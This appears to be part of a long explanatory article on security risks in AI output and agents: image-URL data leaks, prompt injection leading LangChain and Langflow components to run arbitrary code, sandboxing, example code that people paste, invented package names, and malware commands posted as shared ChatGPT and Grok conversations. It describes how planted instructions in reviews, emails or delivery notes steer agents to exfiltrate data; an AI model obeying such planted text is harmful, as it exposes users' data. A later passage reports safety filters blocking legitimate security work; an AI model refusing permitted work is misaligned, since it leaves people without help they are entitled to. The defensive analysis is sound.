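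A sanitiser that removes every script may still allow images. Unless it also checks the image URLs, it will not stop a leak like EchoLeak.

### Content security policy

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page. It lists the sites from which the page may load scripts, images and other material, and it can forbid scripts written directly into the HTML. A strict policy would probably have blocked the script in Lena's answer even though Lenovo's server had failed to remove it. Older websites often can't adopt a strict policy without rewriting their pages, which rely on scripts written into the HTML.

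The browser enforces the policy on its own requests but cannot control what a permitted site does next. In both Copilot cases, a permitted Microsoft service passed the data on. Varonis therefore recommends checking the list for any site that fetches addresses supplied by others. The trackr.live blog post *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* suggests permitting particular paths on a site instead of the whole site, which would allow ordinary pictures from Bing but not its image-analysis service. Large companies may find this hard to maintain, since the list on Copilot's page had dozens of entries.

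The policy also doesn't normally restrict ordinary links. If the user clicks one, the browser requests the full address, including any data in it.

### Isolated frames for generated apps

Escaping and sanitising don't help with an app that the model has written, because the app needs to run its script. Suppose the shop owner asks for an interactive chart of last month's orders. The chat software can run the chart in an isolated frame, a page within the page that the browser treats as a separate origin. The chart's script then can't read the surrounding conversation or use the chat page's session cookie.

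Developers can weaken this protection through the frame's settings. If the frame loads from the same address as the chat page and is allowed to run scripts and keep that page's origin, its script can remove the isolation. Serving generated apps from a different domain prevents this.

Even in a properly isolated chart, the script can send the displayed order data to another server unless a content security policy blocks outside requests. Blocking all of them is safest, but it breaks apps that need live exchange rates or a map. The frame can also show a fake login form, and isolation doesn't stop the user from typing a password into it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to include previews and HTML rendering in their security tests of AI features.

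### Restrictions on automatic fetching

The simplest way to stop leaks through images is not to load outside images in a model's answers. A page can show the image's address as text, or ask the user before loading it. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon responded to a similar flaw in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer making links clickable. Users lose some convenience, and they can still copy an address into the browser. A confirmation prompt helps only if users can recognise private data in a long address, and in the 2024 Copilot case the data was invisible.

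Some services fetch images through their own server so that the outside site doesn't learn the user's IP address. Data in the image URL can still leak, because the server requests the full URL. The relays in the two Copilot cases worked in much the same way.

Agents that open web pages with a tool need similar restrictions, because the tool can leak data in the URLs it requests without involving the user's browser. Willison was impressed by the way Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent this, but he reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the design.

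Reddy and Gujral would also keep email from outside the company separate from the internal documents that the model reads. Strict separation keeps an outsider's instructions out of any context that contains the data they are meant to steal. However, an assistant needs to read a customer's email alongside the company's price list to draft a reply with the right price. Marking outside text as untrusted would let the assistant read both together, but the model might still follow instructions in the marked text.

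## Python run by applications and code interpreters

An ordinary Python program can open any file its user account can open, whereas a browser keeps a page's script away from the computer's files. Many applications still run Python as soon as a model writes it, because a short program can answer questions that a model handles poorly by itself.

### From a question to a result

A model can do arithmetic by generating the digits of the answer, but adding up thousands of rows this way is slow and error-prone. Python does it exactly in a fraction of a second. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter* lists other common uses, such as processing data files and drawing graphs.

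Suppose a shop owner uploads a file of orders and asks which month brought in the most money. The model writes this program, which uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
print(orders.groupby("month")["total"].sum())
```

The application runs the program in a Python runtime, and the program prints a total for each month. The application returns these totals to the model as text, and the model generates an answer that March was the best month. If the column is really called `amount`, Python returns an error, and the model can generate a corrected program for the application to run. A program can also run without errors and give a wrong answer, for example because the file includes cancelled orders.

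This program only reads a file and prints numbers, but nobody checked it before it ran.

### Formulas and programs

LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting language models to data and other software, includes *LLMMathChain* for questions that need only a formula. In its example, "What is 551368 divided by 82", the model turns the question into the formula `551368 / 82`, the NumExpr library calculates it, and the model reports the result, 6724.

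A restricted formula evaluator accepts numbers, arithmetic signs and a few functions, such as square roots, and rejects everything else. At worst, a bad formula can give a wrong number or waste computing time. A formula is less flexible than a general program, which can read the shop's order file and draw a chart but can also delete the file.

Python's `eval` function evaluates an expression and its `exec` function runs a whole program. A developer can pass a model's output to either with one line of code. The output then runs inside the application's process, where it can reach the application's passwords, files and database connections. `eval` handles `551368 / 82` correctly, but it is not limited to arithmetic, because a Python expression can call other functions.

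### The LangChain flaws of 2023

LangChain's calculator used to run the model's output with `exec`, so anyone who could ask it a question could try to make the model write code that did something other than arithmetic. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records that prompt injection could make LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 run arbitrary code.

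In an assessment added to the record in 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and listed no exploitation. The score is for a calculator that an attacker can reach over a network without an account, which fits a public chatbot better than a tool for a few employees.

The second flaw, CVE-2023-36258, was in PALChain, a LangChain component based on a research technique called program-aided language models. The model writes a Python function to solve a problem, and PALChain runs it. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) lists 0.0.247 as the fixed version, but INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only versions before 0.0.236 as affected. A team that relied on the lower number may have stopped updating too early.

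LangChain could switch the calculator to a formula evaluator because the calculator never needed to run general programs. PALChain is meant to run programs, so making it safe means limiting what those programs can access.

The first repair to the calculator was also unsafe. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that NumExpr's `evaluate` function used `eval` without properly sanitising its input, so text sent to the new calculator could still run as Python. Corgea's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via the evaluate function* gives 0.0.308 as the patched version of LangChain. Developers who choose a formula evaluator therefore need to check whether it passes formulas on to Python.

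### Filters and a warning switch

LangChain first tried to make PALChain safe with a filter. According to LangChain's published source code, the filter parses each generated program and rejects it if it contains an import or any of a list of functions that can run commands. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-194* (2023), from a database of flaws in open-source software, records a way around the first fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) records a way around the next fix, using parts of Python that the filter did not prohibit.

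The filter now prohibits those parts too, but like a denylist for SQL, it can never be complete. LangChain's developers warn in the code that these guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers". In *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, a note attached to a code change, they call sandboxing Python "a very hard problem" and conclude that users must set up the isolation outside the Python process.

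LangChain also moved every component that had led to a CVE entry into a separate experimental package, according to its blog. PALChain now does not start unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_code` to true. The old calculator still exists, but LangChain plans to remove it and tells developers to give their agents a calculator tool instead. LangChain began offering isolated environments as a hosted service with *Introducing LangSmith Sandboxes* (2026).

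The `allow_dangerous_code` option makes developers aware of the danger but does nothing to contain the program. A 2026 flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents from ready-made parts, shows how the warning can fail to reach the person who needs it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a Langflow part called the CSV Agent. (CSV is a plain-text format for tables.)

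Langflow had hardcoded the option to true, so people who added the component to an agent never had to make the choice. An attacker could use prompt injection to run Python and system commands on the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 9.8, the same as the 2023 flaws. Langflow fixed it in version 1.8.0, almost three years after the first LangChain record.

### Containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

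A hosted code interpreter runs the model's program on a provider's computers rather than on the application's or the user's. Many providers run the program in a container, which gives it its own view of files and networks but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel or an unsafe setting can let the program escape the container, as happened in the attack on Auto-GPT.

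A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that imitates the hardware. *Agent Sandboxing*, a guide to sandboxing products, rates microVMs, which are small virtual machines, as stronger isolation than containers. MicroVMs usually need more memory than containers.

Product names don't reliably show which kind a provider uses. OpenAI calls its unit a "container" but describes it as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". By default it has 1 GB of memory and expires after 20 minutes without activity, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*. Expiry limits how long a harmful program can stay there, but users can lose a finished chart if they don't download it in time.

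Programmers have converted the Python runtime to WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run, so a model's Python program can run in a browser tab. The program uses the user's processor but can't freely open the user's files. Python in a web page can usually call the page's JavaScript, so it needs an isolated frame, just as a generated web app does.

LangChain also has a Python sandbox for use outside the browser, built on Deno, a program that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. The sandbox takes a few seconds to start. The application can't retrieve files that the Python code writes, so the sandbox suits calculations better than charts saved as image files.

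### What a sandbox still exposes

A sandbox protects the computer it runs on, but the user's data has to be inside the sandbox for the program to use it. According to Oracle's *Code Interpreter*, a container can hold uploaded files, files the model has created and temporary data. A program in the container can normally read all of them.

Suppose the shop owner uploads a file of customer reviews along with the orders, and one review contains an instruction to send the orders to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction and the sandbox has network access, the customers' details leave the company even though no program has escaped the sandbox.

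LangChain's *Sandboxes* warns about such attacks and tells developers never to put passwords or access tokens inside a sandbox, even short-lived ones. It recommends keeping them in a tool outside the sandbox, which the agent can call without seeing them. Some providers have a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests. Both methods keep them secret, but an agent under an attacker's influence can still misuse whatever the tool or proxy allows.

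LangChain also advises developers to block network access when a task doesn't need it. A program without network access can't send the orders anywhere, but it also can't install a missing library or look up an exchange rate. Developers can instead allow only certain addresses. Without such limits, a program may be able to reach internal services that trust any request from inside the company's network.

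Data can still leak when the program has no network access, because the program's output goes back to the model. If the model puts that output into the address of an image, the user's browser may send it out when it loads the image, as in the Copilot attacks.

Sandboxes can also expose one user's data to another. By default, LangChain gives each conversation its own sandbox, but developers can make all conversations with an assistant share one, and files then remain from one conversation to the next. If several customers use that assistant, a program written for one could read another's files.

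### Python on the user's own machine

A hosted interpreter works on a copy of the orders file, so a program that deletes the file there leaves the original on the shop owner's disk. If the same program runs on the owner's computer, it deletes the original and can also reach other projects, saved passwords and any connected office network. LangChain uses a command that deletes files as an example of why an agent's code should run in a remote sandbox.

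Running Python locally has advantages too. Confidential records can stay on the computer if the model also runs there, and users don't have to upload large files. They can get some of the protection of a hosted interpreter by running the program in a local container or virtual machine.

A program that runs directly on an application's server, as it did in Langflow, has the server's permissions, which may include access to every customer's data. One person's question can therefore expose the data of people who have never used the chat feature.

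### An agent with both SQL and Python

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines the design of an agent that answers questions from databases. The agent chooses tables, writes and runs a SQL query, then writes Python to analyse the rows or draw a chart. It repeats these steps until it judges the answer good enough. One example request is "Show the distribution of salaries in department C".

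An attacker who controls the question or some text in the database may try to steal or destroy data, run code on the server or overload it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

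The naive design gives the agent full access to the database and lets it run any Python. This design is the most useful, because people who can't program can ask anything and the agent can keep refining its answer. It is also the least safe, because an instruction in the question or in a single database row can lead the model to write harmful SQL or Python.

In a safer design, the model writes the query and the Python program without seeing any rows, and only the program processes them. The paper puts this design under the heading "plan-then-execute", its name for an agent that commits to a list of actions before reading untrusted data. But the description uses "code-then-execute", the name of a related pattern in which the plan is a program.

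If a customer of the shop hides instructions in a delivery note, the generated program handles the note like any other text, and the model never reads it. But the agent can no longer check whether the results answer the question. For example, if older orders record the month as "3" and newer ones as "March", the chart will show them as two different months, and the model won't detect the error. The agent can still run a single query and draw one chart from the results. The design doesn't protect against instructions in the user's own question.

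Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also put the Python interpreter in a sandbox with only the connections it needs. This stops harmful code from changing production systems or sending data to outside servers, whatever led the model to write it. They see no loss of usefulness. That seems right for a program that needs only the rows and some standard libraries, but not for one that needs live exchange rates. Even in the sandbox, the program can inspect its environment and reveal data through its charts.

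They consider a sandbox less necessary for the SQL queries, because SQL can do less than Python and a database has its own access rights. LangChain's documentation recommends querying CSV data through SQL for similar reasons.

Another option is to have the user approve each step. According to the paper, this is impractical because the number of approvals grows with every question, attempt and query. Automatic guardrails, which screen the model's inputs and outputs, need less attention from the user. However, they use extra computing power, sometimes block legitimate requests, and can miss an attack written to fool them.

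Other patterns in the paper could restore some of what the agent loses when it can't read the data. Counting complaints among the shop's reviews, for example, requires understanding the text. Under the "map-reduce" pattern, a separate model with no tools reads each review and may return only yes or no, so an instruction planted in a review can change only that review's label. The paper does not apply this pattern to the SQL agent, but it would suit questions of this kind.

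The "action-selector" pattern is stricter. The agent only chooses from a list of prepared reports and never reads their contents, so text in the database can't influence it. But users can't get answers to questions the programmers didn't foresee.

The case study bases its conclusions on the structure of each design and doesn't measure successful attacks or lost accuracy. The argument for keeping rows away from the model is strong because it holds no matter how easily the model is fooled. But we don't know how many questions the agent would answer badly if the model couldn't see the rows.

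Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. The shop could have the model write its program before it receives any rows, run that program in a sandbox, and use a read-only database connection. These measures would stop most of the damage from planted text, but an employee could still ask for the salaries in another department. To prevent that, the database has to apply the employee's access rights instead of the agent's.

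## Example code that people copy and run

Sandboxes rarely protect people who copy code from an agent's answer into their own terminal or database tool, where it runs with all their permissions. The agent may call the code an example, which makes it sound safe to try.

### What the word "example" does

Suppose someone at the shop asks an assistant how to empty a table and gets this answer:

```sql
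-- Example: empty a table
DELETE FROM orders;
```

In SQL, two hyphens begin a comment, which the database engine skips. A statement written to delete every order still deletes them all if a comment labels it an example. If the word "example" appears only in the sentence above the code, it normally doesn't reach the database, because a chat page's copy button usually copies only the code.

A human reader may understand from the word "example" that the names are placeholders and the code needs changes. But a name in an example can match a real one by chance, and many shops' databases have a table named `orders`.

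### What honest examples leave out

People who write examples want to show one thing in a few lines, so they leave out much of what a real program needs, such as checks on input. These two lines of Python both look up a customer's orders:

```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The first line puts the name into the SQL statement, so a visitor to the shop's website could type text that changes the query. The second is a parameterized query, which sends the name separately from the SQL. Both return the same orders for "Ana", so testing with an ordinary name doesn't reveal the difference. CodeRefinery's *Security Considerations*, a lesson on AI coding assistants, shows similar pairs for file paths and shell commands.

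Examples also leave out access rules. A sample web page may display any order whose number the visitor enters. A real shop has to check that the order belongs to that visitor, but whoever writes the example can't know the shop's rules. Models have the same problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents almost never wrote secure code when its security depended on a policy that the task didn't state.

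The risk also depends on the reader's software version. Old examples for PyYAML, a Python library that reads settings files, often contain the line `yaml.load(file)`. Before version 5.1, this line could run code hidden in the file. In version 6, it causes an error.

People often write example code with a test system in mind, such as a script that wipes a database before refilling it. If the script reads the database's address from a settings file, it wipes whichever database is listed there.

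### Assistants that repeat examples

A support or documentation assistant searches a company's manuals and builds its answer from the passages it finds. If a note at the top of a page limits the commands below it to test systems, and the assistant retrieves only the commands, the user never sees the note. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

The closest evidence comes from coding agents. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a known memory flaw, then asked agents to rewrite it from a description. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

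All five models, including the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 percentage points to 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. The test had twenty tasks, too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers wrote some of the insecure code themselves.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own insecure code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without such a request, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in only 11.8% of its insecure results and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

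An assistant that finds an insecure example in a manual may repeat it without comment, even if the underlying model could identify the flaw. Developers may then publish code based on that example, which other agents may later find and repeat.

### Copying from Stack Overflow

People copied insecure examples long before chatbots. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, collected 4,019 security-related pieces of Android code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They labelled some by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest, then searched 1.3 million Android apps for matching code.

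"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" reports that 15.4% of the Android apps studied contained security-related code matching snippets on Stack Overflow. Of those apps, 97.9%, or about 15% of all the apps, had at least one insecure snippet. A match doesn't prove that the developer copied from Stack Overflow, since the developer and the person who posted the snippet may have used the same manual. The researchers labeled code insecure only if it was clearly vulnerable.

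On Stack Overflow, a reader may find comments that point out a mistake in an answer. A chatbot's answer usually has no comments from other programmers, although it can fit the reader's project more closely.

### Checking code by running it

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, collected in the summer of 2025. Each account described one task and how the researcher had judged the AI's code. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Inspecting the output and reading the code were less common. About 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by someone else.

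People may have left steps out of a short account, so the true figures are probably higher. O'Brien and colleagues also found that people's confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported.

Running code is a sensible way to check a chart, because a wrong chart does no harm until someone relies on it, but it is too late to check a command that deletes files this way, since the files are gone by the time the result appears.

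Code that runs successfully can also have hidden problems. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes flaws that a working demonstration did not reveal, including out-of-date packages and a fix that silently turned off input validation. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them. One participant abandoned a careful review after reading the AI's confident summary.

Professional developers also miss flaws. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professionals two Java tasks each, such as setting up a secure connection to a server. They did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and one without AI. Copilot helped them write working code but did not significantly improve its security. The researchers had told everyone that security would count, but only two developers mentioned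 it in their prompts, and many wrongly believed their finished code was secure.

Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the code that current assistants write. The developers' behaviour is less likely to be out of date. It is also consistent with *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which examined 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations containing code, from 2023 and 2024, and found that users seldom asked about the code's security. The records don't show what people did with the code afterwards.

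Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), only a minority of participants copied code without careful review, though they were working on security tasks, which gave them reason to be careful. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people who repeatedly checked Copilot's code understood it better, but this may be because good programmers check more.

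These studies mostly cover people writing programs. They don't show how often someone with a computer problem reads a shell command before pasting it, though that matters more for the risk of sudden damage.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually get some of their code from packages, which are libraries that other people have published in a registry. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. One command downloads and installs a package, and the package's code can run during installation or when the program first uses it.

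*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) lists package hallucinations, in which a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, among the hazards of everyday use with no attacker involved. At first, the install command simply fails. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. If an attacker notices the invented name and publishes a harmful package under it, the same command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

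The model's answer can therefore become dangerous later. A saved chat or tutorial may contain a command that failed last month but installs malware today.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes "natural" hallucinations from "induced" ones, where the user's question contains a false name. It also counts a package as hallucinated if someone registered it only after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned about it.

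#### How often models invent names

At the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They asked 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 Python and JavaScript questions, and collected 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

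In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
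| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The best of these models did no better than the best one from 2024, which invented packages at a rate of 3.59%. The large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for DeepSeek, the only open-weight model tested. All five models invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones.

The questions have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates too low. On the other hand, the models could not look anything up, while many agents now can. The rates also may not apply to the stronger models released since.

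Some apparent inventions come from confusing a package's install name with its import name. Python programmers install `scikit-image`, for example, but import it as `skimage`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import lines as hallucinations, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The confusion can still be dangerous if someone tries to install the import name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and its checker flagged 179 of 823 package names. Half of the flagged names did not exist, and the rest, including `skimage`, existed but had suspicious-looking registry entries.

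#### From invented name to harm

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the package registries block some names.

Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models suggested them, only 25 appeared in the registries within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, some of which researchers may have registered to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the tests began. Nobody appears to have counted how many people installed a harmful package because a model suggested it.

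Letting models look up package names cut the average package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Some of the models were very small, which partly explains the high starting rate. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking each name while the model is writing it, so that the finished answer contains only packages on an approved list.

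A check of this kind misses any malicious package that is on its list. Once an attacker has registered an invented name on PyPI, a search there will find it, so CodeRefinery advises people to check who maintains a package, how long it has existed and whether its name resembles a popular one. A company can go further and let its programmers install only reviewed packages, but they then have to wait for each new one to be reviewed.

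### Security flaws in working code

Example code that uses only real packages can still contain a security flaw. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies for such flaws using CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks whose descriptions don't mention security. The models made 100 attempts per task. One automatic test checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an attack input.

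Wu and colleagues set much larger tasks. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six agents to rewrite the affected function, the whole file or a large part of the project. The agents had one attempt and could not see the tests, which replayed an attack against the finished program.

| Study | Examples of models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| de Moura and colleagues, short functions | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 13% of programs worked but were insecure |
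| de Moura and colleagues, short functions | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 28% of programs worked but were insecure |
| Wu and colleagues, 450 larger tasks | Claude Fable 5 (2026), the best of six | 25.1% of tasks had working, secure code |
| Wu and colleagues, 450 larger tasks | All six agents (2026) | 73.6% to 91.3% had working code, 16.4% to 25.1% working and secure code |

The two sets of results look further apart than they are, because Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases. Their figures show what can go wrong in code that handles known dangers, but don't measure how often ordinary answers are flawed. The short functions are more like the examples people copy. Some of Wu's colleagues work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and a Qwen model helped write the tests, but it ranked only in the middle of the six models.

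De Moura and colleagues found that every company's newest main model wrote more code that was both working and secure than its first one did. Almost every model still wrote code with two weaknesses, which let an attacker forge entries in a program's log and alter a website's reply to a browser. Both arise because the code doesn't remove line breaks from the input. Newer models sometimes got worse at particular tasks, so an upgrade does not guarantee safer code.

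A flaw of this kind does harm only if someone untrusted can supply the input. An attacker probably never gets that chance when the shop owner runs a script once on their own file. But if the owner later puts the same script behind a form on the website, anyone can try to exploit the flaw, and the owner may not notice that the risk has changed.

### Safer examples

#### Warnings

A warning is easy to add, but its wording and position matter. A general note such as "review before use" doesn't tell the reader what to look for. Mousavi's participants knew that security would count and many still missed the flaws, though the study had no comparison group without that notice. A warning above the code is also lost when the user copies only the code. A comment inside the code, such as "deletes every row in orders", is copied with it and describes the specific danger. Apparently no one has tested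 whether such comments change what people do.

#### Safe defaults

The evidence is better for examples and libraries that are safe by default, at least when a model follows them. De Moura and colleagues compared Python and JavaScript programs that models wrote to read YAML, the format of many settings files. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working programs were insecure. The JavaScript library's loader was safe by default, and none of the working programs were insecure.

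A similar difference appeared when programs had to check a digital signature. The Python library won't check the signature unless the programmer names the permitted method, and only 4% of working Python programs were insecure, compared with 73% in Go. The tests compared different languages and libraries, so the default may not explain the whole difference. But a safe default helps prevent insecure code whether a model writes it or a person copies it without reading.

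Replacing an insecure example, where someone can, is a better remedy than asking the agent for secure code. When Sun and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every trial where the surrounding code was secure, but in only 68% of trials where it was not.

#### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a command would do without making the change permanent. An example for deleting the shop's test orders in PostgreSQL could look like this:

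```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE is_test = true;
ROLLBACK;
```

The database reports how many rows it deleted and then restores them. If the number is 40, as expected, the user can run the statements again with `COMMIT` in place of `ROLLBACK`. Someone who pastes the example without reading it loses no data.

On MySQL, a rollback can't restore a dropped table, and no rollback can recall an email that a program has already sent. Python's package installer, pip, has a dry-run option, but it may run some of a package's own code to determine its dependencies, so it doesn't protect against a malicious package.

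#### Placeholders that fail

A placeholder is a stand-in that the reader has to replace. A good one causes an error if the reader forgets. For the Bash command that listed a project's files, the author of an example can write:

```bash
ls "${PROJECT:?set PROJECT first}/"
```

If `PROJECT` is empty or unset, Bash prints the message and doesn't run the command, instead of listing the top folder of the file system.

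Names such as `test` or `admin` make poor placeholders because they may exist on the reader's system. Angle brackets are also poor placeholders in shell commands because Bash uses `>` to write to a file and can overwrite one that already exists. In web addresses, a domain ending in `.invalid` is a good placeholder because it will never lead to a real site. Attackers can't register `example.com`, but it leads to a real server, so a forgotten placeholder could still send data there.

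A placeholder in example code protects only people who forget to replace it. It doesn't prevent someone from entering the wrong value, and if an agent fills it in automatically, the user no longer has to pause to choose a value before the code runs.

### Withholding the code

An assistant can also leave out the code and explain the steps in words. This prevents an accidental paste, but some people have a legitimate need for the code. If the assistant won't give a database administrator the SQL statement to delete test orders, the administrator may write it from memory or copy an older one from a website.

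Current models already withhold code in response to some everyday programming questions. In Churilov's tests of such questions, the share of answers with no usable code ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures don't measure caution alone, because they include empty answers and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

The harm is clearer in security work, where a filter that reacts to the subject itself can hinder people who are trying to make code safer. Sun and colleagues wanted Claude Opus 5.5 to help judge whether agents had recalled a project's original code, but its safeguards often blocked the task, so they used the older Opus 4.8. Safety filters had also twice moved Guillemot's work to a different model before the home directory was deleted.

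An assistant has better reason to withhold a single dangerous line than a whole answer. If it doesn't know whether the user is on a live system, it could first give the `SELECT` that counts the matching rows, then offer the `DELETE` once the user has confirmed the number, which delays the user by only a minute. If an outsider has planted a command in a web page, legitimate users lose nothing when the assistant leaves it out.

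## Malicious commands presented as chatbot advice

Since at least late 2025, some criminals have put malicious commands on AI companies' own websites, in pages that look like a chatbot's answer, and used search results and advertisements to bring people there. This method doesn't require an assistant to find and repeat the command.

### ClickFix

ClickFix, a fraud that relies on pasted commands, is named after fake "Fix It" prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*. The prompts claim that a document or video call isn't working and give steps to repair it. Other pages imitate a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from programs. Both tell the visitor to copy a line of text and paste it into a terminal. The line downloads and starts a program.

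The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) dates the first attacks, on Windows, to early 2024. Help Net Security reports that the security company ESET saw ClickFix activity grow by more than 500% in the first half of 2025 and ranked it second to phishing. That percentage doesn't show how many people ran a command.

### Why the usual warnings don't appear

When someone downloads an app with a browser on a Mac, the browser marks the file as coming from the internet, which is called quarantining it. When the user opens the app, macOS checks whether an identified developer signed it and whether Apple has scanned it for malware, a step called notarization. If the app fails either check, macOS warns the user or refuses to open it.

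Microsoft (2026) explains that a command in Terminal, the Mac's standard command-line program, can avoid parts of this process because it doesn't start with a downloaded app. The file it fetches may never get the quarantine mark. Administrators and programmers fetch and run programs this way every day, so an operating system can't simply forbid it.

Security software can still detect the program by what it does afterwards. Microsoft lists several alerts for such behavior in its own product, and an alert of this kind led researchers to the best-known case.

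### A search about disk space

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress examined an alert about data leaving a Mac. Its *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces the infection to a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two links near the top of the results led to a conversation with ChatGPT and one with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both were real pages on the chatbots' own sites, which let users publish their conversations.

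The user opened the ChatGPT page, which had numbered steps and an assurance that the clean-up would not affect personal data. The user copied the command from the page and ran it in Terminal.

The command downloaded a script that prompted for the "System Password", checked it, and used it to gain full control of the computer. The script then installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attackers. If the user had either of two wallet apps, the script replaced it with a fake that asked for the wallet's recovery phrase. AMOS restarted after every reboot.

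Huntress had the malware's files to analyse, so the evidence is strongest for what happened after the user pasted the command. Its researchers also found both conversations and got similar results from other searches, such as "free up storage on Mac". They infer from this a "deliberate, widespread poisoning campaign", which is plausible, but they describe only one infected user and don't estimate how many others there were.

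It is less clear how the links reached the top of the results. The December article attributes their position to search poisoning, or manipulating a search engine to raise a page's ranking. But it also says both links appeared above the ordinary results, where Google usually shows advertisements. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, a later overview, repeats the search-poisoning explanation and then compares the case to one involving sponsored results. Huntress also infers that the user believed the advice came from a trusted assistant, but doesn't quote the user.

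### A fake guide to installing Atlas

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a similar trap for people who wanted Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The first result of a search for "chatgpt atlas" could be a sponsored link to ChatGPT's website. The link opened a shared conversation laid out as a short installation guide.

The guide's command fetched a script that kept prompting for the password until the user entered the right one. It then installed AMOS and a backdoor that let the attackers control the Mac remotely. In this attack, AMOS also copied documents from the desktop and other folders. Kaspersky describes the advertisement, the page and the malware, but no particular victim.

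Kaspersky calls this ClickFix, but Huntress wrote that its own case was "not ClickFix" because it found no fake CAPTCHA or similar lure. They disagree only about the name, since both frauds depend on the victim pasting a command.

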